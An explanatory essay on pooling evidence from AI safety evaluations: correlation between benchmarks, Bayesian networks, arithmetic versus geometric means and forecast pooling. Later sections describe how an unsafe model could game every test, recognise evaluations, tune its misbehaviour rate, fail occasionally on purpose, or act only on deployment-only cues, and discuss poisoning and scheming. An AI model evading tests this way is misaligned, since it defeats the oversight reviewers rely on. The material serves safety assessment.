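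Jagadeesh and colleagues interpret their correlation as a possible sign that different evaluations respond to the same underlying tendencies in a model. When they removed the part of each score that they could predict from a model's general capability, measured with tests of science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell to 0.063. The adjusted figure does not solve the problem either, because the formula requires holding safety constant, and a capable model may be safe or unsafe.

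The figure could also be too low. If all 13 models were safe with respect to some harm, their correlations would describe only shared errors among safe systems. Unsafe systems' results might agree much more closely, for instance if those systems detect testing. With only 13 models, the correlation between any one pair of evaluations also has a standard error of nearly 0.3, even if the models count as independent, and successive models from one developer probably don't. Jagadeesh and colleagues limit their conclusion to these models.

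A suitable study would run the same evaluations on one group of models known to be unsafe and another known to be acceptable, and calculate the correlations within each group. The reference models that Kaur wants laboratories to use for measuring q1 could provide the first group, although there would have to be dozens of them, built in different ways. Without such a study, the reviewer has to choose ρ by judgement or use rules that don't require it.

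### Where a single exponent fails

Even knowing the right correlation is not always enough to combine reports correctly. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that each receive two signals about a yes/no question. Both sources receive the same first signal, which is right 80% of the time. Each source's second signal is private and is right 75% of the time. Each source reports the correct probability given its two signals. When the same exponent was applied to both reports, 0.6 worked best, but it still lost 0.044 bits per round compared with knowing the correct probability. After 100 rounds, the bettor from the earlier simulations would have about a twentieth of the money they would have had by using the correct probabilities.

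The arithmetic shows why. If we treat "safe" and "unsafe" as the two answers, the shared signal has a likelihood ratio of 1/4 or 4, and each private signal has a ratio of 1/3 or 3. The table shows the cases where the shared signal favours safety. The opposite cases are mirror images, and the last column includes them.

| Private signals | Reported ratios | Product | Correct pooled ratio | Exponent needed | Share of rounds |
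|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour safety | 1/12 and 1/12 | 1/144 | 1/36 | 0.72 | 46% |
| One favours safety | 1/12 and 3/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 38% |
| Neither favours safety | 3/4 and 3/4 | 9/16 | 9/4 | −1.41 | 16% |

In the last row, both reports mildly favour safety, but the evidence behind them counts against it, because each source has combined the same reassuring signal with a different worrying one. When the reassuring signal is counted only once, the two worrying ones outweigh it. No positive exponent can turn two ratios below 1 into a combined ratio above 1. Rounds of this kind account for more than four-fifths of the total loss at α = 0.6.

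The formula derived above would have given a sensible exponent here. The two reported log ratios have a correlation of about 0.58 among safe systems and the same among unsafe ones, which gives α = 0.63. With normally distributed scores, using the same exponent in every case loses nothing, because nobody can work out how much of each score came from the shared error. In this simulation, however, a ratio of 3/4 can only come from a favourable shared signal and an unfavourable private one. Somebody who knows how the sources work can therefore reconstruct the signals, count the shared one once and multiply.

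### Putting the shared part into a network

A Bayesian network is a general way to account for this overlap. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows from each fact to the ones whose probabilities depend on it. Barrett and colleagues list Bayesian networks among the methods proposed for measuring confidence in safety cases. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, suggest that these networks may help with correlated evidence about whether AI systems are aligned.

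Suppose two benchmarks use the same AI model to grade answers. The network has four nodes: whether the system is safe, whether the grader works, and the two results. Arrows run from the first two nodes to each result. The grader has a 90% chance of working, whether or not the system is safe. If it works, each benchmark comes out clean for 20% of unsafe systems and 80% of safe ones. If it doesn't work, it misses every harmful answer, so both benchmarks come out clean.

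Once we know the state of the grader, the two results are conditionally independent, so we can multiply within each state and then average over the states:

P(both clean if unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.136

P(both clean if safe) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.676

The pooled likelihood ratio is 0.136/0.676, or 0.20. One clean result has a ratio of 0.28/0.82, or 0.34, so the product for two would be 0.12 and the geometric mean 0.34. For the reviewer who started with a 20% probability that the system is unsafe, the first clean result raises the probability of safety to 92%, and the second raises it only to 95%. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on safety cases, give a rule that explains the small gain. New evidence for a claim adds most when it would be surprising given the old evidence alone, but expected if the claim were also true. After one clean result, a second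 has an 80% chance of occurring, and an 82% chance if the system is safe.

Three clean results from benchmarks with this grader have a pooled ratio of 0.19, but the ratio rises to 0.22 with four and 0.51 with ten. Even a safe system should fail about one benchmark in five when the grader works, so a long run of clean results suggests that the grader isn't working. No fixed discount would predict this rise. With the exponent 1/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], for example, every additional clean result of the same strength lowers the pooled ratio.

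If one benchmark comes out clean and the other finds harm, the network gives a combined ratio of exactly 1, whereas the product of the separate ratios, 0.34 and 4, is 1.37. The network's ratio is lower because finding harm on one benchmark proves that the grader works, which makes the clean result on the other more convincing than it was by itself.

The network also shows that the grader is worth checking. If the developer tested it on transcripts known to be harmful and established that it worked, the two clean results would have a pooled ratio of 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.06. The reviewer's probability that the system is unsafe would fall from 4.8% to 1.5%, even though the check on the grader provides no evidence about the system on its own.

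However, somebody has to supply the probabilities, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the grader had a 99% chance of working, the two clean results would have a pooled ratio of 0.08, and if it had a 70% chance, the ratio would be 0.44. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of numerical confidence methods and one had a positive opinion. The person with the positive opinion had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who complained that proponents of numerical methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods give implausible results. The same complaint applies to the grader example, but it shows that the shared part can be modelled and, unlike a correlation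 chosen by judgement, gives the reviewer a number to measure.

### Many studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI consider much larger bodies of evidence. They imagine that AI agents have written ten research papers, each giving evidence that the next generation of agents is not scheming, that is, not pursuing a hidden objective. The combined evidence would be strong if the papers were independent, but all ten may assume the same theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the papers can all be misleading, even if each is correct about the uncertainty in its own results.

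They trace such correlations to the agents, which may share weights and training data, to human reviewers with shared biases, and to the field's methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique to examine a model's internals. Others may stay unknown, or appear suddenly when a new system gains an ability that many papers had assumed it lacked. A reviewer could keep the correlations manageable by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chooses the papers, the reviewer has to trust its choice.

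Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose three tests each have a 50% chance of being clean, whether the system is safe or unsafe. For safe systems, the results are independent. For unsafe systems, any two results are also independent, but the number of failures is always even. Each result and each pair of results then has a likelihood ratio of 1. Yet three clean results together have a ratio of 2, because they occur a quarter of the time for unsafe systems and an eighth of the time for safe ones. The example is artificial, but it shows that checking every pair for correlation could miss the dependence.

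The argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* is qualitative, and the size of the discount depends on how likely the shared assumption is to be false. Suppose each of the ten papers would halve the odds of scheming if the assumption were true, for a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.001. Suppose also that the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case a scheming system would be as likely as a safe one to produce the ten favourable results. The pooled ratio is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.10. Another ninety papers that relied on the same assumption would leave it at about 0.10.

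## Unknown explanations: when the arithmetic mean is right

The pooled ratio for the ten papers on scheming was a weighted arithmetic mean of two ratios, one for if their shared assumption is true and one for if it is false. An arithmetic mean is exactly right in cases like this, where a system could be unsafe in several ways, only one of them applies, and the reviewer doesn't know which.

### One revealing evaluation out of several

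Suppose a developer learns that somebody may have added poisoned examples to a model's training data. If somebody did, the examples damaged exactly one of three abilities: writing code, giving medical advice or giving legal advice. The developer runs one evaluation for each ability. A poisoned model looks unsafe in the evaluation of the damaged ability and behaves like an unpoisoned model in the other two.

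If the damage is in coding, the coding result has a likelihood ratio of Λ1. The other two results are as probable for a poisoned model as for an unpoisoned one, so each has a ratio of 1. If the results are independent once we know where the damage is, the joint ratio is Λ1 × 1 × 1 = Λ1. Similarly, the joint ratio is Λ2 if the damage is in medical advice and Λ3 if it is in legal advice.

The reviewer doesn't know the location, but can give each one a probability, on the supposition that the model is poisoned. Call these probabilities w1, w2 and w3. The probability of the three results from a poisoned model is then the weighted average of their probabilities for the three locations. Dividing by their probability from an unpoisoned model, which is the same whichever location we consider, gives

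pooled Λ = w1Λ1 + w2Λ2 + w3Λ3

With equal weights this is the ordinary arithmetic mean, which was 0.633 for the earlier ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6. The statistician I. J. Good gives the same rule for any hypothesis that can be true in several mutually exclusive ways. He calls it the "weighted average of factors", where "factor" means likelihood ratio.

The rule seems less cautious given that a clean coding evaluation can rule out damaged coding but has no bearing on legal advice. The results also change the weights. If the model is poisoned, there is now an 84% chance (1.6/1.9) that the damage is in legal advice, so the developer should test that next.

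If the developer repeats all three evaluations with fresh prompts and gets the same ratios again, the reviewer should multiply within each location and then average across locations. That gives (0.1² + 0.2² + 1.6²)/3, or 0.87, which leaves almost no evidence for safety. Squaring the first mean would give 0.40, which is wrong because it lets good coding results offset bad legal ones.

Each Λ in the formula is conditional on its evaluation being the revealing one. A laboratory that ran the coding evaluation on a varied collection of poisoned models would measure a weaker ratio, because two-thirds of those models would code normally. Another of Good's theorems gives the diluted ratio as wΛ + (1 − w). For the three evaluations the diluted ratios are 0.70, 0.73 and 1.20. Their arithmetic mean is 0.88, which is too cautious, and their product is 0.62, which is close to the correct 0.63. A reviewer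 with ratios from a mixed collection should therefore not average them. (The product is only an approximation. If each evaluation always caught damage to its own ability, three clean results would exclude every location and the correct ratio would be 0, but the product of the diluted ratios would be 0.30.)

The arithmetic mean also requires that only one evaluation would reveal the problem. If the poison damaged two abilities, the reviewer should multiply the two ratios in each of the three possible pairs and average the products.

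| Evaluations that would reveal an unsafe system | Calculation | Pooled likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three | (0.1 + 0.2 + 1.6)/3 | 0.633 | 13.7% |
| Two of the three | (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 1.6)/3 | 0.167 | 4.0% |
| All three | 0.1 × 0.2 × 1.6 | 0.032 | 0.8% |

The weights should come from a judgement about where a fault is likely to be, not from the number of evaluations. If most known poisoning attacks target code, the weights might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the pooled ratio drops from 0.633 to 0.28. Adding a fourth evaluation should change nothing if it tests an ability that the poison could not have affected, because its weight is zero. If its ratio is 1, a reviewer who gave all four ratios equal weight would get 0.725.

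### Several models of the same result

The same average applies to a single evaluation if the reviewer isn't sure how an unsafe system would behave in it. Suppose a system gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and everybody agrees that a safe system gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 2,000. One expert thinks an unsafe system does so once in 100 prompts, and another thinks once in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.007 if the first expert is right and 0.77 if the second is.

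A reviewer who finds the two explanations equally credible should average the chances that an unsafe system passes under each, 0.5% and 59%, to get 30%. A safe system passes 77% of the time, so the pooled likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.77, or 0.39, which is also the arithmetic mean of the two separate ratios, 0.007 and 0.77. This lowers the reviewer's probability that the system is unsafe from 20% to 8.9%, whereas the geometric mean, 0.073, would lower it to 1.8%. The clean result nearly excludes an unsafe system of the first kind but does very little to exclude one of the second.

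The earlier advice to take the geometric mean when analysts disagree about the likelihood ratio of one result assumed that their estimates were noisy readings of a single true ratio. Here each expert describes a kind of unsafe system that might really exist. Reviewers can tell the cases apart by imagining a large, careful experiment with reference models. If they expect the measured ratio to fall between the two estimates, the disagreement is mostly noise. If they expect the experiment to show that one expert is right and the other badly wrong, the arithmetic mean is the better choice. Many real disagreements are probably a mix of the two.

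Statisticians call a likelihood ratio averaged over an unknown quantity in this way a Bayes factor. The weights must sum to 1, but some standard priors meant to be neutral have an infinite total. As *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) explains, Berger and Pericchi's *intrinsic Bayes factor* avoids this problem by using the smallest sufficient part of the data to turn such a prior into a proper one, then calculating the Bayes factor from the rest. The choice of data for the first step is arbitrary, so the analyst tries every option and averages the results. *Training samples in objective Bayesian model selection* lists the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the median as the most common averages. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) singles out the arithmetic version because, with enough data, it is equivalent to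 using a particular prior. All these ratios come from one data set, and averaging them deals with an arbitrary step in its analysis, so this literature is a poor guide to pooling separate evaluations. It does show that statisticians have long used both means for likelihood ratios.

### Turning the ratios upside down

Unlike the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean depends on the direction in which people report the ratios, as the two analysts' estimates of 0.05 and 0.2 showed earlier. The effect is larger for the three evaluations. Inverting 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6 gives 10, 5 and 0.625, with an arithmetic mean of 5.21. Converted back to the original direction, this is 0.192, compared with 0.633 before, and the reviewer's probability that the system is unsafe falls from 13.7% to 4.6%.

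Averaging the inverted ratios is exactly right for a different mixture. Suppose a model had faults in all three abilities, and we want to know whether an engineer has since repaired one of them, but we don't know which one it would be. A repaired model does well in one evaluation and behaves like the faulty model in the other two. The earlier derivation applies with the hypotheses swapped, and the result that most strongly favours a repair dominates the average.

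In most safety questions, a single serious fault is enough to make a system unsafe, so few people would call a model safe after someone repaired only one of its three faults. Because of this difference in what the hypotheses mean, it is usually more sensible to average the ratios with "unsafe" in the numerator. A reviewer who chose that direction only because it gave the more cautious number could not defend it against someone who proposed the opposite.

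When both hypotheses are uncertain, no average of the ratios is safe to use, not even the cautious one. Suppose nobody knows how strict the judge in a 520-prompt benchmark is. With a strict judge, the harm rates are 0.01 for unsafe systems and 0.005 for safe ones. With a lenient judge they are 0.001 and 0.0005. A clean result has a ratio of 0.07 in the first case and 0.77 in the second, and the arithmetic mean is 0.42. The correct method is to average the chances of passing for unsafe systems, average them for safe systems, and then divide:

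pooled Λ = (0.005 + 0.594)/(0.074 + 0.771) = 0.71

This is much less reassuring than the arithmetic mean, because a clean result is a sign that the judge is lenient, and a clean result from a lenient judge is weak evidence.

### One alarm among nine reassuring results

The means differ most when one result is extreme. Suppose nine evaluations each give a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and a tenth gives 1,000.

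| Rule | Pooled likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is unsafe, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 100 | 96% |
| Product | 1.95 | 33% |
| Geometric mean | 1.07 | 21% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if an unsafe system would reveal itself in only one of the ten evaluations. In that case the alarm determines the conclusion, because the other nine results show that the fault isn't in nine other places, as we'd expect if it is in the tenth. If an unsafe system would tend to do badly in all ten, the product is correct, and the nine halvings reduce the odds by a factor of 512, cancelling most of the alarm's effect.

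The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the alarm. If the nine reassuring ratios were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the mean would still be about 100, while the product would fall to 10⁻¹⁵. If the nine ratios stayed at 0.5 but the alarm were replaced by equally strong evidence of safety, with a ratio of 0.001, the mean would be 0.45, only slightly below the 0.5 for those nine alone.

A reviewer who uses the arithmetic mean should therefore check the largest ratio first. Suppose it is 1,000 because the alarm goes off for 50% of systems with the relevant fault and 0.05% of safe ones. Now add a 1% chance, which few evaluators could rule out, that a software bug sets off the alarm whatever the system does. The two rates become 50.5% and 1.05%, the ratio falls to 48, and the mean falls from 100 to 5.3. The reviewer's probability that the system is unsafe is then 57%.

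Reporting only the largest ratio can detect a signal less reliably than averaging the ratios. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, compared the two approaches for a signal of unknown position and length in a noisy sequence. The largest likelihood ratio over all stretches of the sequence was the best detector only for the shortest signals, and it could lose considerable power on longer ones. The average was optimal for every length except the shortest, where it was only slightly worse. *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011) adds that the maximum's disadvantage grows as the proportion of affected observations rises.

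Both papers are about detecting signals, not calculating correct odds, but they suggest that the average is a good choice when a fault might show up in one evaluation or in several related ones. The average would have to include the joint ratios of groups of evaluations, as in the "two of the three" row above, as well as the ratios of single evaluations.

### Averaging probabilities is a different calculation

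Tammet and colleagues also simulated unknown explanations, but with probabilities instead of likelihood ratios. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. One source gives a claim a 30% chance of being true if the question is about the English city, and the other gives it an 80% chance if the question is about the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true, which is the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities.

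They repeated the betting game from their earlier simulations with questions of this kind. A bettor who averaged the two probabilities lost nothing. Geometric pooling lost only 0.002 bits per round, but multiplying the odds lost 0.085, more than the 0.060 lost by ignoring both sources and always saying 50%. After 100 rounds, the bettor who averaged would have about 64 times the starting money, and the one who multiplied would have less than a fifth of it. When one reading had a 70% chance of being the intended one, a bettor who still weighted the two equally lost 0.022 bits per round.

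As with the earlier simulations, these losses don't apply to averages of likelihood ratios. From even starting odds, reports of 30% and 80% correspond to ratios of 0.43 and 4. The mean ratio is 2.2, which gives a probability of 69%, whereas averaging the two probabilities gives 55%. The weights also differ between the two examples. In the Cambridge example, they are the overall probabilities of the two readings. In the poisoning example, they are the probabilities of the three locations if the model is poisoned, since an unpoisoned model has no such location.

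The Cambridge calculation would suit a company that has two models, one with a 30% chance of being unsafe and the other with an 80% chance, and will release one of them without saying which. The calculation averages over two different systems. Whether to average several forecasters' probabilities about the same system is a separate question.

### A system that games every test

In the examples so far, every unsafe system would reveal itself in at least one evaluation. Turing (2015), in the wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, warns that one has to bear in mind theories that nobody has suggested yet. He imagines three intercepted messages that all have the same two letters in the 17th and 18th places. He guesses that a rule fixing those letters has a prior probability of one in five million, and calculates that three matches make it a 60 to 1 favourite over chance.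 He then calls this argument partly fallacious because it considers only two of endless possibilities. The rule might, for example, hold for only one day or allow any of four pairs of letters.

For a safety reviewer, the most important explanation of this kind is that the system is unsafe in a way none of the evaluations would reveal. If such a system behaves exactly like a safe one under test, this explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1 whatever the results are. If the explanation has a weight of w0, the pooled ratio can never fall below w0.

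A system that recognises tests and behaves well during them would be unsafe in just this way. Let g be the probability that an unsafe system games every test. Otherwise it fails each test independently with probability d, and a safe system always passes. An unsafe system then passes n tests with probability

Λ = g + (1 − g)(1 − d)^n

A safe system is certain to pass, so the likelihood ratio of n passes equals the probability that an unsafe system passes all n tests. This is the weighted arithmetic mean of 1, for unsafe systems that game the tests, and (1 − d)^n, for those that don't.

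Suppose g is 0.1, d is 0.01 and n is 500. The combined ratio is then 0.106. A reviewer who ignored gaming and multiplied 500 ratios of 0.99 would get 0.0066, about a sixteenth of the correct value. If the reviewer started with a 20% probability that the system is unsafe, they would lower it to 0.16%, when it should be 2.6%. Even an unlimited number of further passes would lower the correct probability only to 2.4%, because 94% of the unsafe systems that pass the first 500 tests are gaming them and will pass the rest too.

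| Probability g that an unsafe system games every test | Ratio after 100 passes | Ratio after 500 passes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.0066 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.017 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.106 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

After 100 passes, it hardly matters whether g is 0 or 0.01. After 500, the difference is a factor of 2.5, and from then on g matters more than anything in the test results.

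Kaur's earlier point that a single policy for tests acts as a bottleneck leads to the same limit. The system's safety can affect the results only through that policy, so the reviewer can't learn more about safety from the results than from the policy itself. Kaur bases this on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information to it. In the example, a reviewer who saw directly that the policy was "pass every test" would have a likelihood ratio of g/1, or 0.1. That is about 3.3 bits of evidence for safety, and no collection of clean results can provide more. Kaur does not present the argument as a proof that the limit is tight, and leaves open whether adaptive attacks could do better on rare harms.

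Adding different evaluations helps only if they are harder to recognise. Suppose half of all unsafe systems would recognise and game a public benchmark, and a tenth would do the same with a more realistic test. If every system that recognises the realistic test also recognises the benchmark, the limit for clean results on both is 0.1, the same as for the realistic test alone. If recognising one test were independent of recognising the other, the limit would be 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, but a system that can recognise a realistic test will probably recognise an obvious one.

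If safe systems sometimes fail, a long run of passes eventually becomes suspicious, as it did with the broken grader. If g is still 0.1, d is still 0.01, and a safe system fails one test in 1,000, the ratio falls to about 0.17 after some 440 passes and then rises. It reaches about 15 after 5,000 passes, because a safe system would almost certainly have failed at least once by then. A cleverer unsafe system could avoid suspicion by occasionally failing on purpose.

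### When the system chooses how often to misbehave

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests and then uses the system 10,000 times. The company initially sees a 50% chance that the system is misaligned, meaning that the system would prefer to write code with security holes. In the paper's "naive" safety case, a misaligned system writes such code on 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances. If the system passes all 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall from 1 to less than 1 in 20,000.

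Adding even a 1% chance that a misaligned system games every test would leave the odds at about 1 in 100, more than 200 times higher. Kovařík and colleagues consider the extreme case of a strategic system that always knows whether it is being tested and cares only about deployment. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so testing provides no evidence about how the system will behave in use.

They also consider the best case for the company, where the tests are so realistic that the system can't distinguish them from real work and has to choose one rate of misbehaviour for both. Suppose good behaviour in deployment is worth no more to the system than not being deployed. Then it gains nothing if it never misbehaves, but the company will catch it if it misbehaves often, so its best rate is about one task in 1,000. At that rate it has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and if it passes,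 it plants about ten security holes in deployment.

The likelihood ratio of passing is therefore 0.37, and more tests don't lower it. With 10,000 tests, the system would still pass 37% of the time, but the extra tests would reduce harm because it would plant only about one security hole in 10,000 uses. So even when nobody can game the tests, multiplying the results of more tests at a fixed d would overstate the evidence, because a strategic system would lower d as n grows. Kovařík and colleagues stress that their models are illustrations, and that a real system might find harms the tests can't detect.

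### Evidence that models behave differently under test

Choosing a value for g requires evidence about how well models recognise tests. Recent studies show that current models often can. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5. Within each family of closed-source models, the newest did best.

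The models in this study answered a direct question about someone's transcript. Li and colleagues point out that this measures an ability, which is separate from a model's tendency to consider unprompted whether it is being tested, or to act on its conclusion. The scores also depended on which model had written the transcript. For real-use transcripts, this accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like other models found them.

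Models also seem to distinguish tests from ordinary use without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects findings from several laboratories. Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In a separate alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 9% of transcripts.

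Counting how often a model remarks on being tested is a common check for whether it is aware of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, apart from one jailbreak evaluation, Beam made such remarks about as often in safety evaluations as in ordinary use. The report also notes that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware.

Recognition matters for g only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. The best evidence for an effect comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a gap of more than 1% in compliance between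 test and deployment conditions, and another in which openly stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that the term "evaluation awareness" is used for several different things, and that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which one they measured. Li and colleagues note that a model might instead behave worse in a test because it realises that its actions have no consequences.

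Averaging more results will not reveal a gap between how a model behaves in test-like settings and in realistic ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One behaves perfectly in test-like settings and badly in realistic ones, and the other behaves well half the time in both. Both models score 50% when averaged over the two settings, so the evaluator has to score the settings separately to see the difference. That difference can reverse a conclusion. In another of their examples, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, which is below the limit of 10%. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%.

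None of these figures can be used as g, the probability that an *unsafe* system games *every* test. The likelihood ratio has a lower limit only when the same unsafe systems get through test after test. If a system instead recognised each test independently 26% of the time, and behaved well whenever it did, its failure rate per test would fall from 1% to 0.74%. The likelihood ratio after 500 passes would then be 0.024 instead of 0.0066, which is weaker evidence, but more tests would make up for the difference.

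Unfortunately, a system could do that while recognising almost nothing. Kovařík and colleagues describe one that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it sees a sign that could not appear in a test. If such a sign turned up in one real task in 500, the system would pass any number of tests and then misbehave about 20 times in 10,000 uses. In their coding example, a misaligned system would do better this way than by misbehaving at random, which would yield only about ten security holes and carry a 63% risk of getting caught.

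## What research on combining forecasts says about the two means

Every rule so far follows from an assumption about how the evaluations are related, and reviewers seldom know which assumption holds. People who combine forecasts have the same difficulty, but they eventually learn the answers to most of their questions, so they can check which rule would have done best. They have long argued over whether to use the arithmetic or the geometric mean. However, they average probabilities that forecasters have already reached, while a safety reviewer has to combine likelihood ratios.

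### The linear and logarithmic pools

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 1%, 1% and 60%. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities, which is 20.7% with equal weights. The logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales them to sum to 1. For a yes/no question, this is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 1/99, 1/99 and 1.5. With equal weights, their geometric mean is about 0.053, which gives a pooled probability of 5.1%.

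If the first two forecasters lower their forecasts from 1% to 0.01%, the linear pool only falls from 20.7% to 20.0%, while the logarithmic pool falls from 5.1% to 0.25%.

Neyman and Roughgarden's *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* connects the choice of pool to how people score forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Compared with trusting a forecaster chosen at random, the logarithmic pool guarantees the largest possible reduction in expected penalty, whatever happens. In the example, it lowers the expected penalty by 0.38 bits whether or not the event occurs, while the linear pool lowers it by 2.4 bits if the event occurs but by only 0.12 bits if it doesn't. If the penalty is the squared error instead, the same reasoning leads to the linear pool.

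Neyman and Roughgarden think the logarithmic pool is especially sensible when forecasters are calibrated, meaning that the events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time. If one calibrated forecaster says 0.1% and another says 50%, the first must have strong evidence. The logarithmic pool gives about 3%, compared with 25% for the linear pool. But if forecasters aren't calibrated, one who says "one in a million" without good reason can pull the logarithmic pool down to 0.1%, even when a colleague says 50%.

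### Shared evidence and the list of outcomes

The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether forecasters update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 20% and 50%, or odds of 0.25 and 1, and both then learn of a result with a likelihood ratio of 4. Pooling first gives odds of 0.5, which the new result raises to 2. Updating first gives odds of 1 and 4, whose geometric mean is also 2, or a probability of 67%. With the linear pool, which averages the probabilities, the order matters. Pooling first gives 35%, which the new result raises to 68%, while updating first gives 50% and 80%, which average 65%.

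This property is called external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that without it, someone could influence the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose evidence. They also explain that the property is desirable only for evidence everyone receives, because separate private results should accumulate.

A different advantage of the linear pool is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the forecasts for that event, so nobody can change it by adding other events to the list. Dietrich and List cite a theorem that, with more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools have this property and also leave unanimous forecasts unchanged.

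The theorem applies only if each forecaster's weight is the same for every event. Suppose one expert is certain that a fault is in a system's code and another is certain that it is in the data. If the first expert gets 90% of the weight on questions about code and the second gets 90% on questions about data, the two pooled probabilities add up to 180%.

The logarithmic pool's result can depend heavily on how the outcomes are divided. One of Neyman and Roughgarden's examples has three outcomes, which we can label "fault A", "fault B" and "safe". The first expert has nearly ruled out fault A and gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The second has nearly ruled out fault B and gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Pooling the three outcomes logarithmically gives "safe" a probability of 94.6%. But if the experts report only whether the system is safe or unsafe, both give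 "safe" 49.98%, and the logarithmic pool is also 49.98%. The linear pool gives "safe" 49.98% either way, which is consistent but doesn't reflect that the experts have nearly ruled out different faults.

### When geometric pooling matches a full Bayesian update

Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, identify conditions under which geometric pooling gives the same answer as the full Bayesian method of treating each forecast as evidence:

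- Everyone starts with the same probabilities, and none of the possible states of the world has a probability of zero.
- Each person learns a true fact that rules out some of the states and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.
- Everyone knows which facts each person might have learned.
- Each person announces an updated probability for every state, not just for one event.

Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of four components. One engineer learns that it isn't in component 4, and another learns that it is in component 1 or component 4. Together they know that it is in component 1. The first engineer's probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and the second's are 1/2, 0, 0 and 1/2. Only component 1 has a nonzero probability from both engineers, so the geometric pool gives it 100%. The linear pool gives it only 42%, and gives component 4 25% even though the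 first engineer has ruled it out.

Baccelli and Stewart prove that under these conditions geometric pooling always matches the Bayesian answer, while linear pooling matches it only if everyone has learned the same thing. The weights make no difference as long as they are positive and sum to 1, because all the useful information is in the zero probabilities people assign, as in the earlier example of people who announced a probability for every sequence of coin tosses.

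The last condition is the hardest for safety reviewers to meet. Suppose the engineers report only their probability that the fault is in an odd-numbered component. The first says 2/3 and the second says 1/2. The geometric mean of their odds gives 59%, even though their combined knowledge makes the answer certain. Reviewers who report only a probability that a system is unsafe lose information in the same way. The second condition is also hard to meet, because a clean result usually makes it less probable that a system is unsafe but doesn't rule it out.

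### The dispute over averaging probabilities or log odds

Jaime Sevilla, whose tests Neyman and Roughgarden cite, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining forecasts. He considers its better performance in tests the strongest reason to use it. It also satisfies external Bayesianity and is more sensitive to extreme forecasts than the average is. In his example, an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with privileged information gives it 1 in 1,000. The average is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider said 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 1.0%, which would fall to 0.33% with the insider's lower forecast.

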